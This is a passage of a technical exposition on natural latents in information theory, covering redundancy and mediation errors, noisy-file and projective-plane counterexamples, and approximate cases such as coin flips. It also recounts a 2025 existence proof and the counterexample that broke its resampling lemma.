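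If Γ is not constant, its value changes at least twice around the ring, because it must return to its starting value. The redundancy errors of every non-constant function therefore add up to at least h(q). A copy of X₁ changes exactly twice and has no mediation error, so its total error is h(q), the lowest possible for a non-constant function. X₁ AND X₂ also changes exactly twice, but it leaves some of the dependence between X₁ and X₂ unexplained. The smallest total error of any function of the pair, constant or not, is therefore the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q), which peaks at half a bit near q = 0.11.

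A latent with its own noise can have a lower total error on the stochastic measure. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are noisy copies of a hidden fair bit Z, each differing from Z with probability 0.058. X₁ and X₂ then differ 11% of the time, so they have the same distribution as before, and Z is an exact mediator. Its stochastic redundancy errors are about 0.18 bits each, or 0.36 in total. On the deterministic measure, Z is worse than a trivial latent, with redundancy errors of 0.32 bits each and a total of 0.64. In numerical searches, Alfred and Jeremy found noisy latents with a stochastic total of about 0.28 bits, and none much below that.

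So three agents with identical predictions could explain the same pair differently. One takes X₁ as the original, another takes X₂, and a third assumes a lost original Z. Each has an exact mediator, but none can determine another's latent with certainty.

### A long file and its corrupted copy

The error can grow beyond half a bit as the observables get larger. Let X₁ be a file of n random bits, and let X₂ be a copy in which noise flips each bit independently with probability 0.11. The two files share about n/2 bits of information, and each trivial latent has a total error of about n/2 bits.

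An observer has to be able to read a redund off X₁ alone, so the obvious candidates are latents computed from X₁, with or without added noise. For such a latent, let a = I(Λ;X₁) and b = I(Λ;X₂). Since Λ is related to X₂ only through X₁, the errors simplify:

- I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = I(X₁;X₂) − b
- I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 0
- I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = a − b

The total is I(X₁;X₂) + a − 2b, which is small only if b is nearly as large as I(X₁;X₂) and a is barely larger than b. Λ must then contain almost everything the files share and almost nothing else.

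Noise prevents this. The ordinary data processing inequality gives b ≤ a, because nobody can learn more about Λ from the corrupted copy than from the file that produced it. A *strong data processing inequality*, the subject of *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015), adds a factor below 1. For the symmetric binary pair, the factor is (1−2q)²:

b ≤ (1−2q)² a.

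If Λ shifts the probability of a bit in X₁ from 0.5 to 0.5 + d, it shifts the probability of the corresponding bit in X₂ to 0.5 + (1−2q)d. For small shifts, information is proportional to the square of the shift, so Λ carries about (1−2q)² times as much information about the bit in X₂ as about the bit in X₁. For larger shifts, the noise destroys an even greater share of the information.

No function of the whole file survives the noise better than a single bit does, because the factor is the same for n independent copies as for one. Information theorists call this property tensorization, and *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) gives it in the form needed here, with the distribution of the input fixed.

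At q = 0.11 the factor is 0.78², or about 0.608, so a is at least 1.644b. The total error is then at least I(X₁;X₂) − 0.356b. Since b can't exceed I(X₁;X₂), we have

total error ≥ 0.644 × I(X₁;X₂) ≈ 0.32n bits.

For a file of 1,000 bits, the two versions share about 500 bits, and any latent computed from the original has an error of at least 322 bits. Mrs. Gerber's lemma, a sharper inequality for binary sequences, raises this bound to about 0.42n. A copy of X₁ with a further 8% of its bits flipped at random reaches the higher bound, so adding a little noise to the file reduces the error, though not by much.

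Once the noise level q is above about 0.147, the factor is below one half and a is more than 2b. The total error then exceeds I(X₁;X₂) for every latent that contains any information about X₁, so a constant is the best latent computable from the original file.

The same limits apply even to one-bit latents. Suppose Alice reduces her file to one bit by any rule, and Bob does the same with his. *A Sharp Mutual Information Bound for Binary Pairs* (2026) proves a conjecture of Anantharam, Gohari, Kamath and Nair which implies that Alice's and Bob's bits share at most 1 − h(q) bits of information, the same as a single pair of corresponding bits in their files. If both of their bits are fair, they must disagree at least 11% of the time, however long the files are. Alice and Bob can reach this minimum by each taking the first bit of their file.

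### Latents that use both files

The lost original is not computed from X₁ alone. A file of n hidden bits like Z has a stochastic total of 0.36n, below the 0.42n minimum for latents computed from X₁. So we also need an argument that covers all latents.

In *Beyond Mutual Information*, Matveev and Romashchenko (2026) study the smallest total stochastic error that any latent can have, which they call the *entanglement* of the observables (unrelated to quantum entanglement). They prove that it is additive, meaning that the smallest error for several independent pairs together is the sum of the smallest errors for each pair.

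The proof is short. Using the definitions, we can write the total stochastic error of Λ as

H(X₁|X₂) + H(X₂|X₁) + 2H(X₁|Λ) + 2H(X₂|Λ) − 3H(X₁,X₂|Λ).

Let (Y₁, Y₂) be a second pair, independent of the first, and let Λ be any latent for the two pairs together. From it we build one latent for each pair. For the Y pair we use Λ itself, and for the X pair we use Λ together with Y₁ and Y₂. The chain rule splits the last term exactly:

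H(X₁,X₂,Y₁,Y₂|Λ) = H(Y₁,Y₂|Λ) + H(X₁,X₂|Λ,Y₁,Y₂).

It also splits H(X₁,Y₁|Λ) into H(Y₁|Λ) + H(X₁|Λ,Y₁). The second term is at least H(X₁|Λ,Y₁,Y₂), since extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, and the same argument applies to X₂ and Y₂. The total error of Λ is therefore at least the sum of the errors of the two smaller latents. Combining the best latent for each pair achieves the smallest possible value of that sum, so a latent that treats the pairs jointly can't have a lower total error.

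When q is strictly between 0 and 1/2, the bits of a single symmetric binary pair are dependent and every outcome has positive probability, so the pair's smallest error is positive. For n pairs, the smallest error is n times as large, whatever kind of latent we allow. If the numerical searches found the true minimum at q = 0.11, the smallest error for n pairs is about 0.28n bits. Deterministic errors are never smaller than stochastic ones, so they grow at least as fast.

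The error grows in proportion to n even when q is small. At q = 0.01, a copy of a single bit is a fairly good natural latent, with an error of 0.08 bits. For a million bits, a copy leaves about 80,000 bits of uncertainty, and nobody could guess the original file from the corrupted one. The error is still about 9% of the shared information, but the two sides can no longer both identify the latent.

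### A random point on a random line

For the noisy files, the best latents are better than the trivial ones by a factor of nearly two, but in other distributions the trivial latents are close to the best possible. The standard example of such a distribution comes from work on whether the mutual information of two variables corresponds to any actual data that they share, a question that *Common information in well-mixing graphs and applications to information-theoretic cryptography* (2024) takes up. Mutual information need not correspond to any shared data.

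The example uses a finite projective plane, a geometry with finitely many points in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The smallest has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. A plane over a field with m elements has m² + m + 1 points and the same number of lines. Each line contains m + 1 points, and each point lies on m + 1 lines. Let X₂ be a random line and X₁ a random point on it.

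Matveev and Romashchenko (2026), in *Spectral Conditions for the Ingleton Inequality*, give the entropies, which follow from counting:

- H(X₁) = H(X₂) = log₂(m² + m + 1), or about 2 log₂ m
- H(X₁|X₂) = H(X₂|X₁) = log₂(m + 1), or about log₂ m
- I(X₁;X₂) = log₂[(m² + m + 1)/(m + 1)], or about log₂ m

With m = 1,024, a point and a line each take 20 bits to specify. Once the line is known, specifying the point takes only 10 more bits. The point and the line therefore share 10 bits, and each trivial latent has an error of about 10 bits.

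Andrej Muchnik proved in 1998 that nobody can extract the shared information of such a pair. He measured information by the length of the shortest program that prints a string, instead of by entropy. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) presents his result that no string containing the shared information is easy to compute both from the point alone and from the line alone.

Suppose Λ is an exact mediator. Given the value of Λ, the point and the line are independent, so every point that remains possible must lie on every line that remains possible. Two different points can't both lie on two different lines, so each value of Λ must determine either the point or the line. That leaves at most m + 1 possibilities for the other.

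Therefore, at most log₂(m + 1) bits of uncertainty about the pair remain once Λ is known. The joint entropy is H(X₁) + log₂(m + 1), so Λ contains at least H(X₁) bits about the observables. The total stochastic error of an exact mediator is the information it contains about the observables minus I(X₁;X₂), so every exact mediator here, including one with noise of its own, has a total error of at least H(X₁) − I(X₁;X₂) = H(X₁|X₂), which is the error of a copy of X₁.

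Exact redunds do no better. Any two points lie on a common line, so the table has a single connected component. Every exact redund is therefore constant, and the error is I(X₁;X₂).

That leaves latents that compromise between mediation and redundancy. In *Spectral Conditions for the Ingleton Inequality*, Matveev and Romashchenko conjectured a lower bound that covers them, and they proved it later in the year in *Beyond Mutual Information*. It applies when X₁ and X₂ are the two ends of a random edge in a graph where all the points on the same side have equally many edges. Here the graph joins each point of the plane to the lines through it. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of the graph, then apart from some very small or very dense graphs, every latent satisfies

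total error ≥ min[I(X₁;X₂), 2 log₂(λ₁/λ₂)] − O(log H(X₁,X₂)).

For the projective plane, λ₁ = m + 1 and λ₂ = √m, so 2 log₂(λ₁/λ₂) is slightly more than log₂ m. The correction grows only like log log m, so in a large enough plane, no latent's error is below the trivial bound by more than a small fraction of that bound.

If the gap between the eigenvalues is large, the graph mixes well, meaning that any large set of points and any large set of lines have about as many incidences between them as one would expect by chance. This constrains a latent. Suppose that a value of Λ narrows the pair down to the incidences between some set of points and some set of lines, with all these incidences equally likely and the points and the lines each evenly represented.

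If the sets are large, the graph among them looks much like a smaller version of the whole graph. The point and the line then still share at least I(X₁;X₂) − 1 bits of information, so the latent explains almost none of their dependence.

If the sets are small, few incidences remain, and H(X₁|X₂) + H(X₂|X₁) falls from about 2 log₂ m to at most log₂ m + 2. The latent must then contain at least log₂ m − 2 bits that one observable reveals and the other does not. These bits count as redundancy errors.

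Either way, the total is at least about log₂ m. For latents in general, the proof divides the conditional distributions into nearly uniform pieces, which introduces the logarithmic correction.

The same theorem applies beyond lines. A random polynomial over a finite field and a random point on its graph also share about log₂ m bits, and no latent captures those bits well. Large random graphs usually mix about as evenly as the graphs in these algebraic examples, so a relation between two variables can lack a good natural latent without being specially designed.

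### Why entropies alone cannot decide

A distribution can have a high trivial bound and still have a good latent. Alfred and Jeremy hoped to show that every latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of the trivial bound, but a comment beneath their post gives a simple counterexample, which they accept.

Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 2k random bits whose first k bits agree and whose remaining bits are independent. The two cards are the case k = 1. Because the strings share k bits and each has k bits that the other lacks, the trivial latents each have an error of k bits, which can be as large as we like. But the first k bits are an exact natural latent.

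These strings have almost the same entropies as the point and the line in a plane with m = 2ᵏ. The noisy files do too, if they have 2k bits and q = 0.11. With k = 10, the three distributions compare as follows, in bits.

| Observables | H(X₁) and H(X₂) | I(X₁;X₂) | Trivial bound | Smallest total stochastic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-bit strings whose first 10 bits agree | 20 and 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
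| A 20-bit file and a copy with 11% of its bits flipped | 20 and 20 | 10 | 10 | about 5.5, the best found |
| A random point and a line through it, m = 1,024 | 20 and 20 | 10 | 10 | not known exactly; in larger planes it approaches the trivial bound as a proportion |

These entropies alone don't determine whether Alice and Bob have a perfect shared concept available or nothing much better than a constant. Matveev and Romashchenko show that this is true in general. For any possible proportions between H(X₁), H(X₂) and I(X₁;X₂), and any small margin δ, some distribution with proportions arbitrarily close to those has no latent with a total error more than δ·H(X₁,X₂) below the trivial bound. But a pair of partly matching strings of suitable lengths has nearly the same proportions and an exact natural latent.

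In 2003, Zhen Zhang asked for which entropies the smallest error can equal the trivial bound. The question is still open. In numerical experiments by Matveev and Romashchenko, the random point and line come very close to equality.

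## Approximate natural latents: expected cases, tests and fragility

Wentworth and Lorell expect many ordinary systems to have approximate natural latents, and give a gas, a die and a Markov chain as examples. The examples are intuitive and informal, with no calculated errors. They also differ in which of the two conditions is supported by an argument.

### The gas, the die and the Markov chain

In the gas example, the observables are the molecular states of two chunks of an ideal gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Redundancy is well supported, because the speeds of a trillion molecules determine the temperature to about one part in a million, so two chunks of that size will almost certainly give nearly the same estimate. For mediation, Wentworth and Lorell say only that they expect chunks that are not too close together to be approximately independent given the temperature, because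 of chaos. This is plausible for an ideal gas, but it also requires that no other unknown quantity can be estimated from both chunks. If the density were unknown too, it could be estimated from both, and the temperature alone would not mediate.

For the die, mediation is assumed as part of what it means to have an unknown bias. Redundancy relies on two long runs of rolls giving similar estimates of the bias, which they do, but this doesn't give the error in bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* adds that the rolls reveal the bias "to reasonable precision", a necessary qualification because no finite number of rolls determines a real number exactly.

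A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that over T steps, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same, while the rest retains almost no information about where it started. Wentworth and Lorell take the initial state and the state after T steps as the observables, and the conserved component as the latent. The conserved component can be determined from either state, and nothing else about the initial state helps to predict the later one. Both conditions therefore follow almost directly from this definition of timescale separation, and the main assumption is that the chain has such a T.

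For example, suppose a molecule wanders between two chambers of equal size. It explores its own chamber within a few hundred steps, but has only a one-in-a-million chance per step of passing into the other. After 1,000 steps, the probability that it has changed chambers is about 0.001, so its final position leaves h(0.001), or about 0.011 bits, of uncertainty about its starting chamber. If the starting chamber is the latent, the other errors are close to zero, whereas a constant latent has an error of 0.99 bits.

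### Half a bit, however many flips

The bias of a coin, by contrast, is a continuous latent. As before, suppose every bias is equally likely and X₁ and X₂ are two batches of n flips. The bias Λ is an exact mediator, so its only error is in redundancy.

Let J(n) be the information that n flips give about the bias. Summing over the possible head counts gives, in bits,

J(n) = log₂ (n+1)! − (2/(n+1)) Σ log₂ k! − n/(2 ln 2),

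where k runs from 0 to n. Someone who has seen one batch has J(n) bits about the bias, and someone who has seen both has J(2n). Each stochastic redundancy error is therefore J(2n) − J(n). Because the bias is an exact mediator, the batches share 2J(n) − J(2n) bits.

| Flips per batch | Shared information, in bits | Each redundancy error of the bias, in bits | Total error as a share of the shared information |
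|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 105% |
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.49 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.50 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 5.54 | 0.50 | 18% |

For large n, J(n) is close to ½ log₂ n − 0.60. The shared information therefore grows like ½ log₂ n − 1.10, while each redundancy error approaches half a bit.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) explains this by noting that Bob's batch doubles Alice's sample, however many flips she has seen. This halves the variance of her estimate, and halving the variance of a normal distribution lowers its entropy by half a bit. The same argument applies to any smoothly varying parameter once there is enough data, including the temperature of the gas.

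More data therefore makes the error small relative to the shared information, but not in absolute terms. The bias is slightly worse than a constant with ten flips per batch and far better with 10,000, but its total error is larger with 10,000. The absolute error matters because the bounds in the translation theorems are in absolute bits.

The half bit comes from the continuous range of possible biases. If Carol knew that her coin came up heads either 40% or 60% of the time, 1,000 flips would leave less than a hundred-millionth of a bit of uncertainty about which bias it had. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* includes the speculation that errors like these partly explain why minds and other systems rely on discrete schemes such as symbolic language and the genetic code.

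On the deterministic measure, the exact bias fails because its redundancy errors are infinite. Rounding an estimate of the bias makes these errors finite. Let Γ be the estimate from the first batch, rounded to intervals about five standard errors wide. The first batch determines Γ exactly. Under a normal approximation, the second batch leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about Γ, and the mediation error is about 0.53 bits, for a total of about 1.25 bits at any large n. Narrower intervals make it harder for the second batch to determine Γ, and wider ones leave more of the dependence between the batches unexplained.

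The stochastic total can go below 1 bit if the latent leaves a little of the dependence unexplained. The exact answer is known for two normally distributed observables with a positive correlation ρ. As *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) points out, the simplest exact mediator then has redundancy errors of ½ log₂(1+ρ) each, which approach half a bit as ρ approaches 1. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* uses a theorem by Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar to work out the whole trade-off. If the latent leaves the observables with a correlation of r, its mediation error is −½ log₂(1−r²), and the smallest possible sum of its redundancy errors is

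log₂[(1+ρ)/(1+r)].

When ρ is above ½, the total error is smallest at r = ½. As ρ approaches 1, each of the three errors at r = ½ approaches 0.21 bits, and their total approaches 0.62 bits. When ρ is ½ or less, no latent has a smaller total error than a constant.

The error of the best latent grows as the two observables become more alike, but drops to zero when they are identical, because either one can then serve as the latent.

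### Grouping many observables into two chunks

Wentworth and Lorell first treat 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 observables. Any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias, so the latent meets the weaker form of redundancy. But the error bound they prove is poor because it grows with the number of observables. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another instead.

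In the coin example, grouping flips into chunks greatly reduces the error under the stronger form of redundancy, where each observable must suffice on its own. A thousand flips give 4.38 bits about the bias and one flip gives only 0.28, so each single flip has a redundancy error of 4.10 bits. If the flips are grouped into two chunks of 500, each chunk has an error of about half a bit.

For a fixed latent, grouping variables into chunks never increases the errors under the stronger condition. A chunk contains at least as much information about the latent as any one of its members, and dependence between members of the same chunk no longer adds to the mediation error. In the gas, neighbouring molecules may interact in ways that the temperature doesn't explain, but this doesn't matter if they are in the same chunk.

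Dividing the variables into chunks weakens the conclusion. A latent for two chunks explains only what the chunks have in common, and the theorems apply only to agents who accept the same division.

### Resampling as a test of existence

Each of these examples starts with a guessed latent, such as the temperature or the bias, and then checks it. If that latent fails, another might still succeed. Resampling avoids this problem by building a candidate from the distribution itself.

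Suppose there are three observables. For each one, we draw a fresh value from its distribution given the original values of the other two, so no fresh value influences another. The candidate latent is the list of fresh values, X′ = (X₁′, X₂′, X₃′). For example, if the observables are three batches of coin flips, we produce X₁′ by drawing a bias from the posterior given the second and third batches and flipping a coin with that bias. We do the same for X₂′ and X₃′, drawing a new bias each time.

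If a good natural latent exists, each observable is roughly that latent together with private noise. The other two observables reveal the latent but not the noise, so redrawing an observable conditional on the other two keeps the latent and replaces the noise.

X′ is *competitively optimal*, which means that its errors are at most a fixed multiple of the errors of any other latent. To see why, let Λ be any latent with a mediation error of m and stochastic redundancy errors of at most r in the stronger sense. Any one observable then nearly mediates between the other two:

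I(X₂;X₃|X₁) ≤ I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(X₂;X₃|X₁,Λ) ≤ r + m.

Since X₃′ comes from the distribution of X₃ given X₁ and X₂, the triple (X₁, X₂, X₃′) has the same distribution as the original triple. The inequality therefore also holds for X₃′, which makes X₃′ a latent over X₁ and X₂ with redundancy errors of at most m + r. The bound for stochastic latents given earlier now applies:

I(X₃′;X₁,X₂|Λ) ≤ m + 2(m + r) = 3m + 2r.

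The same holds for X₁′ and X₂′, so X′ contains at most 9m + 6r bits about the observables beyond what Λ provides. Replacing Λ with a single observable adds at most r bits, so the redundancy errors of X′ are at most 9m + 7r.

Mediation then comes for free. Since X₁′ is related to (X₂, X₃) exactly as X₁ is, H(X₂,X₃|X′) is at most H(X₂,X₃|X₁). Subtracting H(X₂,X₃|X₁,X′) from both sides gives

I(X₁;X₂,X₃|X′) ≤ I(X′;X₂,X₃|X₁).

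So the dependence that X′ leaves between one observable and the other two is no larger than the corresponding redundancy error.

The bound also lets us test whether a latent with given errors can exist. If X′ has a redundancy error of R, then any latent with mediation error m and redundancy error r must satisfy 9m + 7r ≥ R. For three long batches of coin flips, a normal approximation gives R ≈ 0.77 bits, slightly lower than the 0.79 bits for the bias itself. An exact mediator for these batches (m = 0) must therefore have a redundancy error of at least 0.11 bits, however long the batches are. The test doesn't show whether any latent comes close to that limit, because the constants 9 and 7 leave a wide gap between the errors we can achieve and those we can rule out.

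The proof needs at least three observables because its first step uses the third. X′ contains fresh noise, so a positive result establishes only a stochastic natural latent. A negative result counts against both stochastic and deterministic natural latents, because deterministic errors are never smaller than stochastic ones.

The error that readers found in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) in 2025 does not affect the proof of competitive optimality. The error concerned a claim about redrawing a latent from a single observable. Competitive optimality concerns redrawn observables, and its proof uses only the chain rule and a previously established bound.

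### Three variables that mediate between one another

A simpler test is to look for a natural latent among variables already measured. *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural* (2025) suggests searching datasets for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The post's main proof later failed, but the test doesn't depend on it.

To see why the test works, take X₃ as the latent for X₁ and X₂. Its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|X₃), and its stochastic redundancy errors are I(X₃;X₂|X₁) and I(X₃;X₁|X₂). Each error is small exactly when the variable conditioned on nearly mediates between the other two. All three can be estimated from the data without inferring a hidden variable.

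A reader of the post gave the example of temperature, a mirror that may be foggy and skin that may have goose pimples. Given the temperature, the mirror gives no further information about the skin. If goose pimples appear at the same temperatures as fog, someone who has seen the mirror also learns nothing more about the temperature from the skin. The three variables therefore pass the test, even though neither the mirror nor the skin reveals the exact temperature. The deterministic natural latent is then whether the temperature is on the foggy side of the threshold. Another reader pointed out that the example depends on the two thresholds being about the same. If the skin reacted at 15 degrees and the mirror at 10, goose pimples and a clear mirror together would show that the temperature was between 10 and 15 degrees.

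Three equal batches of coin flips are another such triple. The dependence between two batches given the third is 2J(2n) − J(n) − J(3n), which approaches ½ log₂(4/3), or 0.21 bits. So a third batch of flips has a total error of about 0.62 bits as a latent for the first two, while the true bias has a total error of 1 bit. The third batch does better because it leaves out fine detail about the bias that one batch alone could not have revealed. Its total also matches the best possible total for two normal observables that are very highly correlated.

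A triple can pass without being interesting. Three independent variables pass perfectly, as do three copies of one variable, so a test must compare the triple's errors with those of the trivial latents. An unmeasured latent may exist even if no measured triple passes.

*Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural* proposes this test, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* proposes an experiment on the learned representations of neural networks. The second post's theory predicts that as two observers' views of an object overlap less, their best shared concept loses whole features one at a time instead of gradually blurring. Neither post reports results from real data, so the support for natural latents in such systems still comes mainly from intuitive examples and calculations with known distributions.

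### Tiny mixtures

Alice and Bob have so far made exactly the same predictions. In practice, two agents would agree only approximately, and their natural latents then need not match, even approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a LessWrong post from June 2024, gives an example.

A channel receives a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. X₂ is a copy of X₁ if the channel works, and a million new random bits if it is broken. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

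Alice and Bob can each use a trivial latent. Alice takes X₁, whose only error is H(X₁|X₂). Since X₂ leaves X₁ uncertain only if the channel is broken, this error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, or less than a billionth of a bit. Bob takes a constant, whose only error, I(X₁;X₂), is also less than a billionth of a bit in his model.

Both latents are nearly perfect, but Alice's contains a million bits about the observables and Bob's contains none. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. In general, with N bits and a probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the divergence is about M bits, the errors are about N/2ᴹ, and the latents differ by N bits. If M is large, N can be far larger than M without making the errors noticeable.

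Fifty bits is tiny compared with a million, but it is still a very strong disagreement. Alice and Bob are each almost certain that the other is wrong about the most important fact in the system, and seeing X₁ and X₂ once would settle the matter. Readers of the post made a similar objection. One doubted that slightly different training data would separate two agents like this, and compared the example to a single decisive experiment that changes how researchers think about the brain. On this view, a short message should sometimes be able to change an agent's concepts completely. The counterexample still rules out the hoped-for theorem that a small divergence guarantees similar natural latents.

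A single latent can still suit both agents. Let Γ equal X₁ if the two strings match, and otherwise take the single value "different". Given Γ, almost no dependence remains between the observables. Someone who sees only one string is unsure only whether the strings match, so each redundancy error is h(2⁻⁵⁰), and the total is less than 10⁻¹³ bits for both Alice and Bob. Γ is therefore a better natural latent than either of the original two, and both agents can define it by the same rule. They disagree only about which values to expect, since Alice expects a million-bit string and Bob expects "different". Another reader similarly suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses apart, with separate latents for each, instead of looking for one latent for the blend.

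The resampled latent X′ gives more general, though looser, agreement. An addition to the post from July 2024 compares the rules that the agents use to generate X′ from the observables. For n observables, the average divergence between Alice's rule and Bob's is at most n times the divergence between their predictions, because by the chain rule each fresh value contributes at most the full divergence. For the channel, the limit is about 100 bits, far below a million. The limit becomes loose when there are many observables, which is another reason to group them into a few chunks.

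One can also require a latent to stay approximately natural for a mixture of models, whatever weights the models have. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a latent that meets this requirement is approximately natural for each model separately. In the channel example, X₁ fails the requirement because its error is about 500,000 bits when the channel is equally likely to work or to be broken. Γ meets it, with a total error of at most about 2 bits at any weights.

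These results help agents who choose the right latent, but they don't extend the translation theorems to agents who only approximately agree on the observables. A reply on the LessWrong page for Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper confirms that the theorems are not robust to approximate agreement, but adds that there are other ways around the problem "to some extent".

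## The conjecture linking the two versions and the failed proof of 2025

Wentworth and Lorell can guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's only if her latent is deterministic. But the most obvious latents, such as the exact bias of a coin, are usually stochastic. In April 2025 they conjectured that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, and offered $500 for a proof. The conjecture is that if some latent over X₁ and X₂ has a mediation error and stochastic redundancy errors of at most ε, then some latent has a mediation error and deterministic redundancy errors of at most roughly ε.

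"Roughly" allowed a factor of 2 or 3, perhaps more. The bound had to hold for every ε and shrink to zero along with ε. Under the conjecture, a deterministic latent must exist, but it need not resemble the stochastic one. The converse needs no proof, because deterministic errors are never smaller than stochastic ones.

Stochastic natural latents are more general, and the test with three measured variables makes them easier to find in data. Bob can identify a deterministic natural latent in his own model. If the conjecture is true, a translatable latent exists whenever three variables pass the test, even if nobody has found it yet.

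### Thirty-two coins

A reader of the bounty announcement tried the idea on a simple case. There are 32 coins, labelled in binary from 00000 to 11111, and the coin labelled k lands heads with probability k/31. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it 200 times, then another 200 times. The observables are the two head counts, and the latent is the label.

The label is an exact mediator. But 200 flips determine a bias near 0.5 only to within about 0.035, and neighbouring coins differ by 0.032. By a normal approximation, one batch leaves about 1.7 bits of uncertainty about the label, which is the size of each deterministic redundancy error. The other batch removes about 0.45 bits of that uncertainty, which is the size of each stochastic redundancy error.

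Most of the uncertainty is in the last few binary digits, so the reader proposed keeping only the first digit, which shows whether the coin favours heads. Wentworth replied that this bit satisfies the redundancy conditions but not the mediation condition, for the same reason that the median fails it in the example of Carol's coin.

| Digits of the label kept | Mediation error, in bits | Each deterministic redundancy error, in bits | Total error, in bits |
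|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Dropping digits from the label improves redundancy but worsens mediation. Keeping three digits is a reasonable compromise here, with a total less than twice the label's stochastic total of 0.9 bits. With a million flips per batch, the two conditions would not conflict, because each batch would reveal the whole label.

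Wentworth thought this was a good approach. But a proof would have to show that every distribution has a suitable cutoff, and some latents have no digits to drop. For example, in the symmetric binary pair with a lost original Z, the latent is already a single bit. The best function of the pair is a copy at low noise and a constant at high noise, so no gradual rounding of Z leads from one to the other.

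### The proof of August 2025

Four months later, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof with a factor of 9. They assumed that every combination of values has positive probability and started from any latent Λ whose largest stochastic error is ε.

The proof first resamples the latent, replacing Λ with a new latent Λ′ drawn from P(Λ|X₂), so that Λ′ depends on X₁ only through X₂. This makes one redundancy error, I(Λ′;X₁|X₂), exactly zero. According to a lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the other, I(Λ′;X₂|X₁), is at most 9ε.

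The same lemma also bounds the mediation error, which is the dependence between X₁ and X₂ given the latent. Suppose we keep Λ and redraw X₁ from P(X₁|X₂) instead. The three variables then have exactly the same joint distribution as X₁, X₂ and Λ′, because in both cases X₁ and the latent are independent given X₂. So we can treat X₁ as the resampled latent, with X₂ and Λ as its observables, and the lemma bounds the mediation error by 9ε as well.

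Next, the proof replaces Λ′ with a *Pareto-optimal* latent that is at least as good on all three errors. Pareto-optimal means that no other latent reduces one error without increasing another. One error of Λ′ is zero, so the same error is zero for the new latent.

The proof then assumes that a Pareto-optimal latent minimises some weighted sum of the errors. At a minimum, small changes to the rule P(Λ | X₁, X₂) have no first-order effect on the sum. Let v be the weight on the mediation error and w the weight on I(Λ;X₂|X₁). If λ and μ are two values of the latent that can both occur with x₂, the first-order conditions reduce to

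w log [ P(λ|x₂) P(μ) / ( P(μ|x₂) P(λ) ) ] = (v + w) log [ P(x₁|λ) / P(x₁|μ) ].

The left side does not involve x₁, so the ratio P(x₁|λ)/P(x₁|μ) is the same for every x₁. Since both distributions sum to 1, the ratio is 1. So λ and μ imply the same distribution of X₁.

The last step merges all such values. Afterwards only one value can occur with each x₂, so the merged latent Γ is a function of X₂. Merging can't increase the redundancy errors, and it doesn't change the mediation error, which equals I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;Λ) for a latent that depends on X₁ only through X₂. Because Γ is a function of the observables, its deterministic and stochastic errors are equal. One of its redundancy errors is zero, and the other is at most 9ε, as is its mediation error.

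This was an existence proof and gave no method for finding the Pareto-optimal latent. Wentworth and Lorell called the merging property "a very welcome surprise" and expected to largely abandon stochastic latents.

### The flaw in the resampling lemma

In October 2025, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that the lemma was false. They had been working through the proof, hoping to improve the factor of 9, and took about 20 hours to find the problem.

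The lemma's proof begins by scaling the errors down. With probability 1 − p, it replaces the latent with a blank that gives no information, which multiplies every error by p. If a bound holds whenever the errors are tiny, it must then hold for all errors. For tiny errors, the proof replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with an ordinary squared distance:

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)², in units of natural logarithms.

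Three steps connect the resampled latent's actual distribution to the one that perfect redundancy would require, and each step has length at most √(ε/2). By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two distributions is at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring the 3 gives the factor of 9.

But the approximation is good only if the ratio of P to Q is close to 1 for every outcome. Scaling multiplies both probabilities of each non-blank outcome by p, so it doesn't change their ratio. If an outcome is a million times as likely under P as under Q, it contributes over six times as much to the true divergence as to the approximation, however small p is.

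In Alfred and Jeremy's first counterexample, the error grew by a factor of more than 10. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it until the factor was unbounded, using distributions with probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹. Both teams had seen similar cases in earlier numerical searches but had mistaken them for rounding errors. Only arbitrary-precision arithmetic showed that they were real.

A much simpler pair shows the same failure. Let two bits have these probabilities:

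| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 1 − 2δ | δ |
| X₁ = 1 | 0 | δ |

Let Λ be a copy of X₁. Its only error is H(X₁|X₂), which is 2δ bits, because X₂ leaves X₁ uncertain only when X₂ = 1, and then by one bit. Now draw Λ′ from P(Λ|X₂). If X₂ = 0, then Λ′ = 0, and if X₂ = 1, then Λ′ is a fair coin toss. For small δ the new redundancy error is

I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) ≈ (δ/2) · (log₂(1/δ) + 0.44).

| δ | Error of Λ′ divided by error of Λ |
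|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.6 |
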